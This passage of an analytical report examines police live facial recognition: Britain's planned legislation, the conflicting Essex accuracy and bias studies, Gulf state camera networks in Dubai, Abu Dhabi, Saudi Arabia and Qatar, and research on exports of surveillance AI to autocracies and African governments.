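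The group's legal objection is that people in Britain generally don't have to identify themselves to the police unless they have broken the law. Handheld recognition could make that right largely meaningless for anyone with a custody photograph. The police have the strongest case for using the app on someone who is unconscious or confused, or on a suspect who gives a false name. Rules that limited the app to such cases would keep most of the benefit.

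### The law and watchdog announced in November 2026

Britain has no law specifically about facial recognition. Police rely on common law powers, general legislation on human rights and data protection, and their own policies. On 4 November 2026, after a consultation that closed in February, the government announced that it would legislate. It plans to do so through a Police Reform Bill.

The new law would require police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence, and would allow it only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would advise on standards and monitor compliance, and could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using it. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*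 (2026) would extend the rules to other public bodies and merge existing oversight roles into the new watchdog. The government would consult the watchdog before setting the standards for police in a legal code of practice, and businesses such as shops would get a separate code.

The requirement that wanted people "could" be present may restrict police very little. In the Met's latest full year, about one passer-by in 1,500 set off a correct alert, so officers could reasonably believe that someone on the watchlist would walk down almost any busy London street. The High Court noted that footfall is not a reason for choosing a site under the Met's current policy, and the new law would need a similar limit to have much effect.

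William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but considers much of it unfinished. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster asks which safeguards Parliament will write into the law and which the government will leave to the code, which ministers can usually change more easily than an Act. Webster also asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and staff. Webster had watched recent deployments and seen that practice differed between forces.

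Ministers and police defend the technology mainly by pointing to results. Mahmood called facial recognition "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching". In Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), Rowley argues that criminals exploit new technology and that policing will fail if it can't keep up. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, conceded that live recognition had "a difficult start" but expects it to catch many more criminals, provided an officer makes the final decision.

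Civil liberties groups disagree about how far the law should go. Statewatch wants a ban in most cases, while Big Brother Watch wants police to halt new deployments at least until Parliament has acted. Liberty objects especially to the timing, and its director, Akiko Hart, told Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, that the Met should pause its use of the technology until the law is in place. Statewatch also points out that objections based on inaccurate software will become less convincing as the software improves. The objection to scanning millions of innocent people would remain even if the software never made a mistake.

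Both sides cite public opinion. The Met says 80% to 85% of Londoners support live recognition. In Home Office research from 2025, 64% of the public supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports polling in which most Londoners had concerns, including about errors and privacy. These results are compatible, since people can want the police to use the technology to catch rapists and still worry about what else the police will do with it.

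The expansion is moving faster than the legislation. As of 17 November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament, and the Met was due to start using its West End cameras within weeks. The new cameras could scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day, according to Foot. At the Met's 2024–25 rates, scanning 300,000 faces a day would produce about 200 alerts and nearly 100 arrests, compared with fewer than three arrests a day from live facial recognition across London that year. The actual figures would probably be much lower because many of the same people pass every day, but the Met would still need far more officers on the street to respond.

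## Essex: one system tested in two ways

British police forces publish how many of their live alerts were correct, but not how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. Police in Essex, a county just east of London, commissioned two independent studies that measured this for the system they have used since August 2024. The software comes from Corsight, an Israeli company, and Essex sets it to raise an alert when a match scores at least 55 out of 100. At that threshold, it recognised 89% of the people it should have in one study and 50.7% in the other.

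### What each study did

The higher figure comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reused video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, during which 401 actors, extras and police cadets walked through the crowd about ten times each. It added their photographs to a watchlist of about 180,000 custody images and ran the video through Corsight's software. To measure false alerts, it removed those photographs from the list and counted how often the software matched the participants with somebody else.

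The system gave seven false alerts in almost 4,000 walks, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.17%. Police use much shorter watchlists, so the laboratory scaled the rate down to 0.017% for a list of 18,000 and 0.002% for a list of 1,800. All seven false alerts came from three people, so these rates could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of Cambridge University tested the force's own equipment. Their report, *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*, was published in March 2026, the same month as the laboratory's. According to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, 188 actors walked past working police vans in Chelmsford. The February 2025 test produced 2,251 observations, about 12 per actor. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow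 Essex Police pause* gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR) as 50.7%.

### Why the results are so far apart

Chance can't explain a gap of almost 39 percentage points. Even if the system had always recognised half the actors and never recognised the other half, the standard error of the Cambridge figure would be less than 4 points. The mix of sexes and ethnicities can't explain the gap either, because the laboratory's TPIR was at least 86% for every combination of the two that it reported.

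The conditions probably matter more. The laboratory's volunteers sat for a well-lit photograph on the day of the test, then walked past the camera in bright summer sun. The organisers had told them not to bunch together or look down at their phones as they approached. In February the light is weaker, and hats and scarves hide more of the face. Even on sunny days, the laboratory's TPIR ranged from 84% on one visit to Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

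The vans' cameras may also have captured worse images. At the time, Essex's system tried to match faces as small as 50 pixels. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites guidance that recognition works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, which is more than the full width of a 50-pixel face. Faces get bigger as people approach, but a crowd or a bad camera angle can hide them once they are large enough. The software version could also have differed. A live system has to keep up with the crowd, while the laboratory could process a recording with no time limit.

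In November 2025 Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised the force to bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed. In its summary of the tests, Essex Police doesn't explain the difference or mention the 50.7%, and says both studies show that the algorithm "performs at a high level".

One of the force's own checks favours the Cambridge figure. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), by the detective superintendent who authorises Essex's deployments, describes a deployment in Southend in October 2024 that produced four correct alerts and one false one. Staff later replayed the footage with the threshold lowered to 40, and the software flagged four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist. At the laboratory's rates, lowering the threshold that far should add only about one person for every 15 already found, but in Southend it doubled the number. This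 is one deployment, and staff judged the extra matches by eye, but it suggests that the vans were missing about half the wanted people who passed.

The laboratory's test is better for comparing Corsight with other software, because the laboratory also ran a rival's algorithm on the same footage. The Cambridge figure is a more believable estimate of what an Essex van could do in 2025, but even it may overstate the van's performance. The actors were willing to walk past the cameras, whereas Essex Police normally publishes the date and place of each deployment several days ahead, so wanted people can stay away.

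### What a longer watchlist does

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The table combines the laboratory's false alert rates with the TPIRs from both studies.

| Watchlist | TPIR | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 89% | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 1,800 | 50.7% | 10 | 2 | 84% |
| 18,000 | 89% | 18 | 17 | 51% |
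| 18,000 | 50.7% | 10 | 17 | 37% |
| 180,000 | 89% | 18 | 170 | 9% |
| 180,000 | 50.7% | 10 | 170 | 6% |

False alerts rise with the length of the list because the software compares every face with every image on it. If p is the chance that one such comparison produces a false match, and N is the number of images, then:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ N × p, as long as N × p is small

At a threshold of 55, the laboratory's results imply that p is about one in 100 million. At that rate, a camera that compared everyone with all 16.5 million records in the Police National Database would wrongly flag roughly 15% of passers-by. This extrapolates far beyond anything the laboratory tested, and a list of wanted people would be much shorter.

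A national watchlist would also include more of the people walking past, but their number would grow more slowly than the list, because somebody wanted in Newcastle rarely walks through Chelmsford. Most of the extra names would only add false alerts, so the share of correct alerts would fall. It therefore makes sense that, for less serious offences, Essex typically limits the list to the town where the van is parked.

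Police could raise the threshold instead. The laboratory found that each 3.5-point increase roughly halves the false alerts, so a list ten times as long needs a threshold about 12 points higher to keep false alerts at the same level. A smaller rise, from 55 to 63, cut the TPIR from 89% to 83%. The drop could be much larger on the street if many wanted people there score only just above 55.

The laboratory's false alert rates are probably too high for Essex. At those rates, with watchlists of about 2,000, the 2.6 million faces the force scanned in its first year would have produced about 50 false alerts. The force recorded four, though it may have counted many passers-by more than once. The laboratory's false alerts at this threshold also all involved Black or Asian volunteers, and two-thirds of its watchlist was Black or Asian, a far higher share than in Essex.

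### Differences between groups

Both studies found that the system was best at recognising Black men. In Cambridge's test, it correctly identified Black people more often than others, and the difference was statistically significant. Jennings puts the gap between Black and white people at about 10 in every 100. The system also recognised men more often than women.

At the same threshold, the laboratory measured a TPIR of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but did not find the variation between groups significant. This is weak reassurance, because the laboratory tested all six combinations of sex and ethnicity together, and the gap between Black and white men alone is about three times its standard error. Picking out the two most extreme groups afterwards exaggerates the significance, but the difference is in the same direction as the one Cambridge found.

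This kind of bias affects people who are on the watchlist. Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender's chances of being identified "are greater if you're Black". Essex Police reviewed its past deployments and found no disparity after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. The review couldn't have found the problem Bland described, because people the system misses don't set off an alert and the force doesn't normally record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists.

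False alerts matter more for people not on the list. Four of the six false identifications in the Cambridge test were of Black people, who made up 24% of the observations, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If the six were independent, chance would produce at least four about 3% of the time. But each actor walked past repeatedly, so one actor's face could account for several of the errors. The researchers called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive". Jennings summarized their results more confidently than they did, saying that "disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification".

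The laboratory recorded too few false alerts at a threshold of 55 to compare groups. At 50 and below, the differences between groups were significant, and Black women had the highest rate of false alerts. Cambridge had suggested a threshold below 55, but the extra false alerts would fall mainly on Black people.

Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, told Essex that a threshold of 51 would identify 1.7% more people but increase false alarms by 0.23%, which was "not necessarily worth" it. The false-alarm figure fits the laboratory's full list of 180,000. With Essex's list of about 2,000, the change would add only two or three false alerts per 100,000 faces. But if 20 of those faces belonged to wanted people, it would add just a third of a correct alert on average, so keeping the threshold at 55 was reasonable. Lowering it would be easier to justify if the vans gained many more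 identifications than the laboratory's footage suggests, and there is some sign of this in the Southend replay.

### The pause and the restart

Essex's system produced three false alerts in nine days in August 2025, after one in the previous year. The first came from a tiny image file that the system should have rejected. In the second, the two people looked alike and the score was just above the threshold. The third involved a profile photograph of a missing child and scored 75, far above any false alert in the laboratory's test. On its website, Essex Police blames poor-quality images for all four false alerts, but Jennings says the second August image was of reasonable quality and the third was well above the recommended file size.

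The force stopped deployments on 26 August. Jennings links the pause both to these alerts and to the Cambridge findings, while a spokesperson quoted in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* mentioned only the potential bias. The public found out in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published an audit.

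During the pause, the force raised the minimum size of a live face to 60 pixels and began rejecting watchlist images in which the face was less than 100 pixels wide. Corsight also changed the algorithm to reduce the bias. Jennings dates the laboratory's testing to May 2025, so neither study seems to have covered the updated software.

Deployments resumed in April 2026. The later figures below come from a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

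| Period | Deployments | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | Arrests | Arrests per deployment | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | 76 | 2,586,230 | 350 | 120 | 1.6 | about 21,600 |
| From April 2026 | 22 | 353,000 | 173 | 57 | 2.6 | about 6,200 |

The force's records support the announcement, showing 44 arrests from about 281,000 faces in 16 of the new deployments. They also list one incorrect intervention on a day with no incorrect alerts. This could be a typing error, or officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct match.

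Arrests per face scanned rose by a factor of three and a half, but arrests per deployment rose by only about 60%. The rest of the improvement came from scanning fewer than half as many faces at each deployment. The new minimum face size may have contributed to this drop by excluding distant faces from the count. Better software, busier watchlists or better-chosen sites could each explain some of the extra arrests. Even after the restart, Essex scanned about twice as many faces per arrest as the Met.

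### Crime around the vans

Bland and Verrey also studied whether the deployments affected crime. Big Brother Watch summarises the result as "no noticeable impact on crime" during or after them. How much this means depends on the study's statistical power (its chance of detecting an effect of a given size), which the campaign group's summary does not include.

A hypothetical example shows why statistical power matters here. Suppose police normally record 10 offences a day around a van's location, and researchers study 40 days of deployments. They would expect 400 offences, and chance alone would often move the total by 20. Crime would have to fall by about 14% for them to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if they knew the normal level of crime exactly. A study of that size would probably miss a fall as large as the 10.5% the Met reported in Croydon. But Essex had fewer than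 two arrests per deployment in its first year, so a fall that large would have been surprising there.

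## The Gulf states: city-wide camera networks

Dubai's police credited face recognition with hundreds of arrests in 2018, two years before London's Metropolitan Police started using it operationally on live video. They began looking for the software around mid-2016, when it was just becoming accurate enough for government use. If the arrest figures are right, few forces have got results so quickly. But nearly all the evidence on the Gulf's camera networks comes from police officers, officials and suppliers, and some of their figures contradict each other.

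### Oyoon, from camera to patrol

Dubai Police launched Oyoon, Arabic for "eyes", in January 2018. The National reported that the force would add tens of thousands of cameras with face recognition over two years, in time for the Expo 2020 world's fair. The programme also connects cameras that other organisations already owned. Its committee includes the State Security Agency, the transport authority and big property developers such as Nakheel, and it sets standards for every security camera in the emirate, according to OpenGov Asia. A 2019 BuzzFeed News investigation, based on hundreds of procurement and regulatory documents, found that private video systems must connect to a central platform called VideoGuard, which gives the police access.

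Cameras send live video to a central command centre, where software compares faces with a database of photographs. Officers can start a search by uploading a mugshot. In 2017, a police director said in Biometric Update's *Dubai Police turn to AI and biometrics for crime prevention* that a match would automatically alert officers on the beat. These descriptions leave out the match threshold, the length of the watchlist and the share of wanted people the cameras miss. They also don't make clear whether anyone checks a match before a patrol stops the person.

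It is uncertain whose software does the matching. The procurement records show that the police sought NeoFace Reveal, a program from Japan's NEC that matches photographs and crime scene video against a database, but they may not have bought it. Hikvision had already supplied Dubai with thousands of cameras, and Huawei signed a memorandum with the police on public safety technology, according to RCR Wireless News. That memorandum committed the two sides only to work out how Huawei's products might help. IBM and the Chinese company SenseTime also sought business in Dubai.

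### Dubai's figures

Four numbers about Dubai circulate widely, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 cameras | 2019 | The Metro only |
| 319 arrests | 2018 | All of Dubai, credited to face recognition |
| 550 arrests | 2018 | One police district, with face recognition and number plate readers |
| More than 300,000 cameras | 2021 | All cameras monitoring Dubai, whoever owns them |

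The first two come from a talk by Ali Al Shehi, a criminal investigation officer, reported by Gulf News (2019). Later accounts tend to treat the 5,000 cameras as the whole system. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), for instance, describes them as covering tourist sites, public transport and traffic. But Al Shehi said that there were 5,000 in the Metro and "thousands more in the city", so dividing the arrests by 5,000 gives a meaningless rate.

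Many of the Metro cameras probably lacked facial recognition in 2019. *Facial recognition system for Dubai public transport*, an undated radio news item, describes the technology as still coming to public transport and mentions AI cameras in the Expo 2020 station, which opened in 2021.

The larger arrest figure is for a "smart area" project. Khaleej Times reported 550 arrests, of 109 wanted people and 441 suspects in various crimes. Gulf News' *Face recognition cameras help nab 550 wanted suspects in Dubai* attributes the arrests to a single police station, Al Muraqqabat. One district can't have had more face recognition arrests than the whole city, so the two officers must have counted differently.

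Al Muraqqabat's 441 suspects may include people whom officers traced by number plate, or from ordinary footage after a crime. The 109 wanted people seem much more likely to have been found through a live watchlist, and they could easily be among the 319 counted citywide. The citywide total may instead leave out the district, because the district's cameras fed the station's own operations room. Since the two totals may overlap, adding them could count some people twice.

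The figure of 300,000 cameras comes from a tweet by Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, reported in Gulf Business' *Dubai monitored by 300,000 cameras, one of the world’s safest cities* (2021). The tweet also mentioned Oyoon, but did not say that all the cameras belonged to it or could recognise faces. The total is far above the tens of thousands planned in 2018, so it almost certainly includes cameras in hotels, malls and offices. It therefore does not show that Oyoon grew sixtyfold from the Metro's 5,000 cameras.

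Even the higher arrest figure for Dubai is only about three arrests every two days. The Met made 962 arrests in a year from 203 deployments, most of them lasting a few hours. Dubai may have fewer wanted people to find, but its results don't suggest that a permanent network catches far more of them than a few vans do.

No newer arrest total seems to have replaced these. Milipol (2026), which runs a security trade fair in Paris, was still citing the 319 arrests in September 2026. Recent police statements mostly give other measures. Al Muraqqabat's officers responded to serious incidents in 1 minute 38 seconds in 2025, and 98.9% of residents said they felt safe, according to Gulf News' *Al Muraqqabat Police wins three awards and achieves full security coverage*. Ata (2026), in *Dubai Police reports near-perfect public safety scores*, gives a citywide daytime score of 99.9%. A score that high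 can hardly improve, so it can't show whether a new camera system helped. Foreign residents, whose right to stay depends on the state, may also hesitate to tell the police that they feel unsafe.

The newest equipment is a driverless patrol vehicle that recognises faces and alerts the operations room. Ali (2026) saw it at a police summit in November and described it in *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles*. Kuwait plans to put robots in shopping malls and link them to its interior ministry's face recognition system, according to the US International Trade Administration. Neither account mentions an arrest.

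### Falcon Eye

Abu Dhabi started earlier than Dubai and took longer. Middle East Eye's *Falcon Eye* traces the emirate's network to AGT, a Swiss-based company owned by the Israeli businessman Mati Kochavi. In 2008 AGT won an $816 million contract to protect Abu Dhabi's vital facilities. In February 2011 its local partners announced another $600 million in deals for sensors and a command system that became Falcon Eye. One manager's LinkedIn profile gave a delivery date of March 2013, but the official launch came in July 2016, more than five years after the deals.

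That gap overstates the delay, because parts of the system were running before the launch. FLIR, the American company that supplies the video management software, quotes an Abu Dhabi official who by about 2018 had relied on the software for six years. Cisco, another American company, supplied data centre equipment, according to Computer Weekly's *ADMCC monitors Abu Dhabi with Cisco technology*.

In 2014, Abu Dhabi's police solved a murder without recognising the killer's face. A woman wearing a niqab, which covers most of the face, stabbed an American in a shopping mall and drove off in a car with hidden number plates. Police followed her movements through the city's cameras and caught her within three days, according to CityLab's *Why Abu Dhabi Doubled Down on CCTV Surveillance* (2016). They had enough cameras along her route, and enough staff to go through the footage, to do this for one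 very serious crime.

Falcon Eye's launch statement, in Zawya's *For a Safe Society and a Sustainable Economy* (2016), describes thousands of cameras across the city and thousands more in important buildings. FLIR later gave a total of more than 45,000 sensors. The two accounts are compatible, since the network was growing and FLIR's total covers the whole emirate. Neither gives the number of cameras that recognise faces; FLIR describes cameras with "video analytics and/or facial recognition". Neither account gives a number of arrests, so Falcon Eye's results can't be compared with Oyoon's.

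Most of the uses in the launch statement are mundane, such as catching drivers who park illegally or use the hard shoulder. The list also includes watching for "human assemblies in non-dedicated areas", which would cover protests as well as social gatherings.

An anonymous source told Middle East Eye that "every person is monitored from the moment they leave their doorstep". Face recognition could not have tracked everyone this way before the 2016 launch, because even the best software of the time missed many people in open spaces. Number plates and phones would have been much easier to follow than faces.

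In August 2025 Abu Dhabi's police agreed to develop new tools with Presight, a data analytics company. Khaleej Times' *AI to help Abu Dhabi Police detect traffic violations, security threats* (2025) mentions ChatGPT-like assistants for officers and faster detection of traffic offences. Basic camera installation is evidently still unfinished. The newspaper Al-Ittihad reported that the emirate's monitoring centre began a year-long campaign on 16 November 2026 to bring residential and commercial buildings into line with the national rules on cameras. The centre was already planning in 2016 to make buildings install them.

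### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's best-documented system counts people instead of identifying them. The worst of the fatal crushes at the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, killed up to 2,300 people in 2015. Officials now use software to estimate crowding from more than 15,000 cameras in and around Mecca, according to The Express Tribune's *AI, drones and thousands of cameras to keep pilgrims safe* (2025). An official told AFP that the software detects emergencies "even before they occur" (Al-Monitor, 2025).

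The Saudi Data and AI Authority runs two platforms with the interior ministry. Baseer measures crowd density in the Grand Mosque, including the area where pilgrims circle the Kaaba, so that staff can see which spots are filling up, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA*. Sawaher analyses footage from more than 5,000 security cameras at 80 locations during the Hajj, according to HSE Review's *Saudi Arabia leverages advanced technologies for pilgrim safety*. Some or all of these cameras may be among the 15,000, but the two figures come from different agencies.

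Al-Monitor reported no comparable disaster in the decade after 2015, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the software helped. It lists five mass-casualty disasters in the 27 pilgrimages from 1990 to 2015. Leaving out the years when the pandemic shrank the pilgrimage to a tiny fraction of its usual size, there were seven pilgrimages from 2016 to 2024. At the earlier rate, all seven would have escaped disaster by chance about a quarter of the time. The authorities also have other ways to control the crowd, such as checking identity cards. Checkpoint staff scanned pilgrims' cards more than 3.5 million times during the 2026 season, according to the Ministry of Hajj and Umrah (2026). These scans let the authorities identify who is entering without having to recognise faces in a crowd.

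Sawaher is also meant for ordinary policing. In 2024 SCAI, a state-owned AI company, announced an alliance with two other Saudi companies to launch it in the kingdom's cities (SCAI, 2024). SCAI's *Empowering Safer Cities with AI* refers to smart cameras in Riyadh. A law described by the Saudi Gazette (2022) requires many venues, including museums and places of business, to run security cameras around the clock and keep the recordings. SCAI calls the effect on Riyadh "transformative", but this marketing claim doesn't establish how many people the cameras have identified.

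There is even less evidence for Qatar. Organisers of the 2022 World Cup monitored eight stadiums from one command centre, using a system that they said included face recognition. Press reports before the tournament gave figures ranging from 15,000 to 22,000 cameras. Those figures cover equipment installed for a month-long event and don't measure how many people Qatar identified or arrested. Stadiums are also easier to monitor than streets, because spectators enter through gates and, in this case, had registered with their passport details.

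### Why the Gulf might move faster

Gulf governments have advantages in putting the equipment they buy to use. They can afford it, and they have small areas to cover. Al Muraqqabat's station, for example, serves 835,000 residents in 36.5 square kilometres. Rulers can also order the police, the transport authority and private landlords to connect their cameras, whereas China's government spent years trying to get thousands of agencies to share theirs.

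Gulf governments also have a photograph of almost everyone. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population in the UAE and Qatar, and about two-fifths in Saudi Arabia. They need residence permits, and the UAE requires every resident to have an identity card backed by biometric records. Abu Dhabi's police can also identify people by their eyes, according to the UAE government. Police with access to these records don't have to build a photograph database from arrests, as British police largely do. If a foreigner causes trouble, the state can deport them without proving anything in court.

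Courts and legislatures in the Gulf states are unlikely to stop a deployment, whereas South Wales Police had to suspend live facial recognition after losing in court. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found that the UAE had no law on AI in criminal proceedings as of March 2026, and that its data protection law exempts data held by security and judicial authorities.

Dubai's timetable fits this explanation. Its police first claimed arrests about two and a half years after they began seeking software, and less than a year after Oyoon's launch. Abu Dhabi had the same advantages but still missed its delivery date by three years. Timing may explain much of the difference. Dubai bought when the software was ready, whereas Abu Dhabi signed its main contracts when face recognition still performed badly on the street.

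The lack of outside scrutiny also makes it harder to know whether the cameras work. BuzzFeed News reported in 2019 that nobody had independently audited the UAE's systems for accuracy or bias. British forces publish how many faces they scan and how many false alerts they get, so outsiders can spot inconsistent figures. A Dubai officer can announce 319 arrests without saying how many innocent people police stopped.

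### Crime

Dubai police also credited the cameras in Al Muraqqabat with cutting crime, but the two newspapers reported the claim differently. Gulf News reported that the cameras cut Dubai's crime rate by 25% in a year. Khaleej Times reported that the system helped reduce "disturbing crimes" from 25 to one. Both reports include the number 25, so one of the papers may have garbled the same announcement.

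The first version is implausible, because cameras in one district could hardly cut crime across a whole city by a quarter. The second describes a fall of 96%, which is too steep to be chance. But the police decide what counts as a disturbing crime, and neither newspaper compares Al Muraqqabat with a district that had no new cameras. The arrests are better evidence than either crime figure that the cameras were useful, though some of those suspects would have been caught anyway.

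### Prosecutions of dissidents

The UAE has among the most political prisoners per head in the world, according to Kristian Coates Ulrichsen, a scholar quoted by BuzzFeed News. In the best-known cases, the evidence came from phones and the internet. In 2018 a court sentenced Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist, to ten years in prison for posts on Facebook and Twitter. The government had kept him under heavy surveillance, and hackers had targeted his devices with spyware, but the posts were public, so prosecutors had little need for spyware or cameras to find them.

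Khaled Ahmad, a Palestinian computer engineer, was working for a firm controlled by a senior official when security agents detained him in Abu Dhabi. They took his phone and computer and tortured him during questioning. He gave them false passwords, but they appear to have broken into his phone anyway. After five months they deported him without explanation. The UAE also hired American operatives to hack the iPhones of hundreds of activists, political leaders and suspected terrorists, according to a Reuters report cited by BuzzFeed News.

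Saudi Arabia has also used informants. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent, in a case about access to the private account details of the kingdom's critics.

Cameras could still play a role. Mansoor used to leave his phone at home and meet people in hotel lobbies, according to Nicholas McGeehan, a former Human Rights Watch researcher. That is a sensible precaution against spyware, but it would fail against a hotel camera that could recognise both people. Police arrested Mansoor in 2017, before Oyoon began, so his case can't show what the system has added. The State Security Agency sits on Oyoon's committee, and it could use a match to decide whom to watch without presenting it in court.

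Joe Odell, who campaigns for political freedom in the UAE, told BuzzFeed News that the surveillance aims to prevent people from mobilising in the streets. Street protests in the country were already rare before face recognition, so there is no obvious fall in protest to attribute to the cameras. Some people have protested since, including Bangladeshi workers who marched in several Emirati streets against Bangladesh's government in July 2024. Within days, a court in Abu Dhabi sentenced 57 of them to prison. Cameras may have helped police find them so quickly, but marchers had also posted videos of themselves online.

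## Countries that import surveillance systems

Many governments that import surveillance systems are much poorer than the Gulf states and have found it easier to buy cameras than to keep them working. Vendors announce the sales, but finding out what happened afterwards takes an auditor, a journalist or a member of parliament. They have investigated most often in Uganda, so the evidence from there is much better than the evidence from Kenya, Pakistan or Serbia.

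### Who buys

The most complete list of sales is in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2025 paper by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who also studied police AI and protest in China. It covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136. China accounted for 250 of them and the United States for 215.

The economists started with the sources behind an index of AI surveillance that Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published in 2019. Only 313 of its 1,300 citations described an actual deal, so they then searched surveillance companies' websites and news about the companies.

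The table covers the 100 largest economies.

| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals, and autocracies and weak democracies got about three-quarters of theirs from countries other than China. Beraja and colleagues nevertheless conclude that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI". They mean more likely relative to their imports of other advanced technology, such as robotics, which they estimate like this:

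Deal = β₀ + β₁ × Autocracy + β₂ × AI + β₃ × Autocracy × AI + controls

Deal is 1 if a particular exporting country sold a particular technology to a particular importer, and 0 if it didn't. Autocracy is 1 if the importer is an autocracy or weak democracy, and AI is 1 if the technology is surveillance AI. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. β₁ is about −0.04, so an autocracy or weak democracy is about 4 percentage points less likely than a comparable mature democracy to buy advanced technology other than surveillance AI from a given country. For surveillance AI, β₃ offsets about 3 of those points. Autocracies and weak democracies are therefore about as likely as comparable mature democracies to buy surveillance AI, which stands out among their imports only because they buy less of other advanced technology.

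China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a comparable mature democracy, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. American sales showed no such pattern. Chinese aid doesn't explain the difference, and neither do the limits a few American companies put on their own sales from 2018, since the pattern was similar before then. Buyers may prefer the price or features of Chinese systems, but the data can't show this.

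Democracies buy these systems as well as dictatorships. Feldstein's updated index, in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022), lists 97 countries with AI surveillance, of which 52 were democracies. The French city of Marseille, for instance, bought thousands of cameras from the Chinese company ZTE.

### Unrest, purchases and weaker elections

Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that when unrest in one of these countries was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher, though this estimate is barely statistically significant. They found no such link for mature democracies, for American surveillance AI or for other advanced technology.

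The economists interpret this as evidence that unrest causes purchases, partly because purchases don't rise in the years before unrest. But their data are yearly, so a contract signed in January and a riot that November are recorded as happening at the same time. A government could also buy cameras because it expects trouble at an election later that year.

Elections in the same countries also got worse. Beraja and colleagues measured them with an index that covers such things as whether the opposition can run, whether the media are biased and whether voting is peaceful. Across 46 autocracies and weak democracies, the index fell by an extra 0.5 to 0.7 points in those that bought one standard deviation more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. That is a large difference, roughly one standard deviation of the index among such countries.

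The study doesn't support the conclusion that the cameras damaged the elections. It measures the decline from 2005–2007 to about 2020, but more than half of the deals date from 2018 or later, so much of the decline could have come before the purchase. A further test, limited to the two years after a purchase, also finds a decline, but a government that is tightening political control would probably buy cameras and rig elections at around the same time. Such governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest. Purchases of American surveillance AI were associated with a decline of similar size, though that estimate is less certain. Beraja and colleagues call the imports and the decline possible "joint outcomes" of a move towards greater political control.

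Only 1 of the 21 countries that had bought more Chinese AI during unrest later became an established democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that had bought less. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11% of the time.

A deal is also weak evidence that a government can watch anyone. The economists found most of the deals in companies' announcements, and know the value of only about 5% of them. One entry on their list is a Huawei case study about a "safe city" in Laos, and another is a German company's security equipment for a bridge. Each counts as one deal, whether or not the system was ever finished.

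### What 11 African governments got for $2 billion

Eleven African countries have together spent at least $2 billion on AI surveillance of public spaces, according to a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, reported in IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria spent the most, over $470 million. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, the South China Morning Post reported. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports that soft loans, which charge less than market interest rates, typically pay for the systems. Governments can therefore open a command centre years before they have to repay the loans.

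A typical purchase was 2,000 to 5,000 cameras. That is a small network by Chinese standards, since the town of Xiqiao alone planned 1,400.

The researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems reduced crime, and few prosecutions, according to *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a summary of the study by the law firm CMS. Tony Roberts, who co-wrote the study, told ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, that "in no country have we observed any effort to measure their effectiveness". The cameras may still work, but a government that had borrowed to buy them would have good reason to measure a large fall in crime.

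The study's other main finding is that governments often use the systems against opponents. Its co-editor Wairagala Wakabi, who runs an African internet policy organisation, argues this in CIVICUS's *African Governments Are Using “smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026). The two findings can both be true because catching ordinary thieves requires cameras in thousands of places and officers who respond quickly, while a few good cameras around a city's main square can record most of a rally.

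### Kenya: an early purchase and a 46% claim

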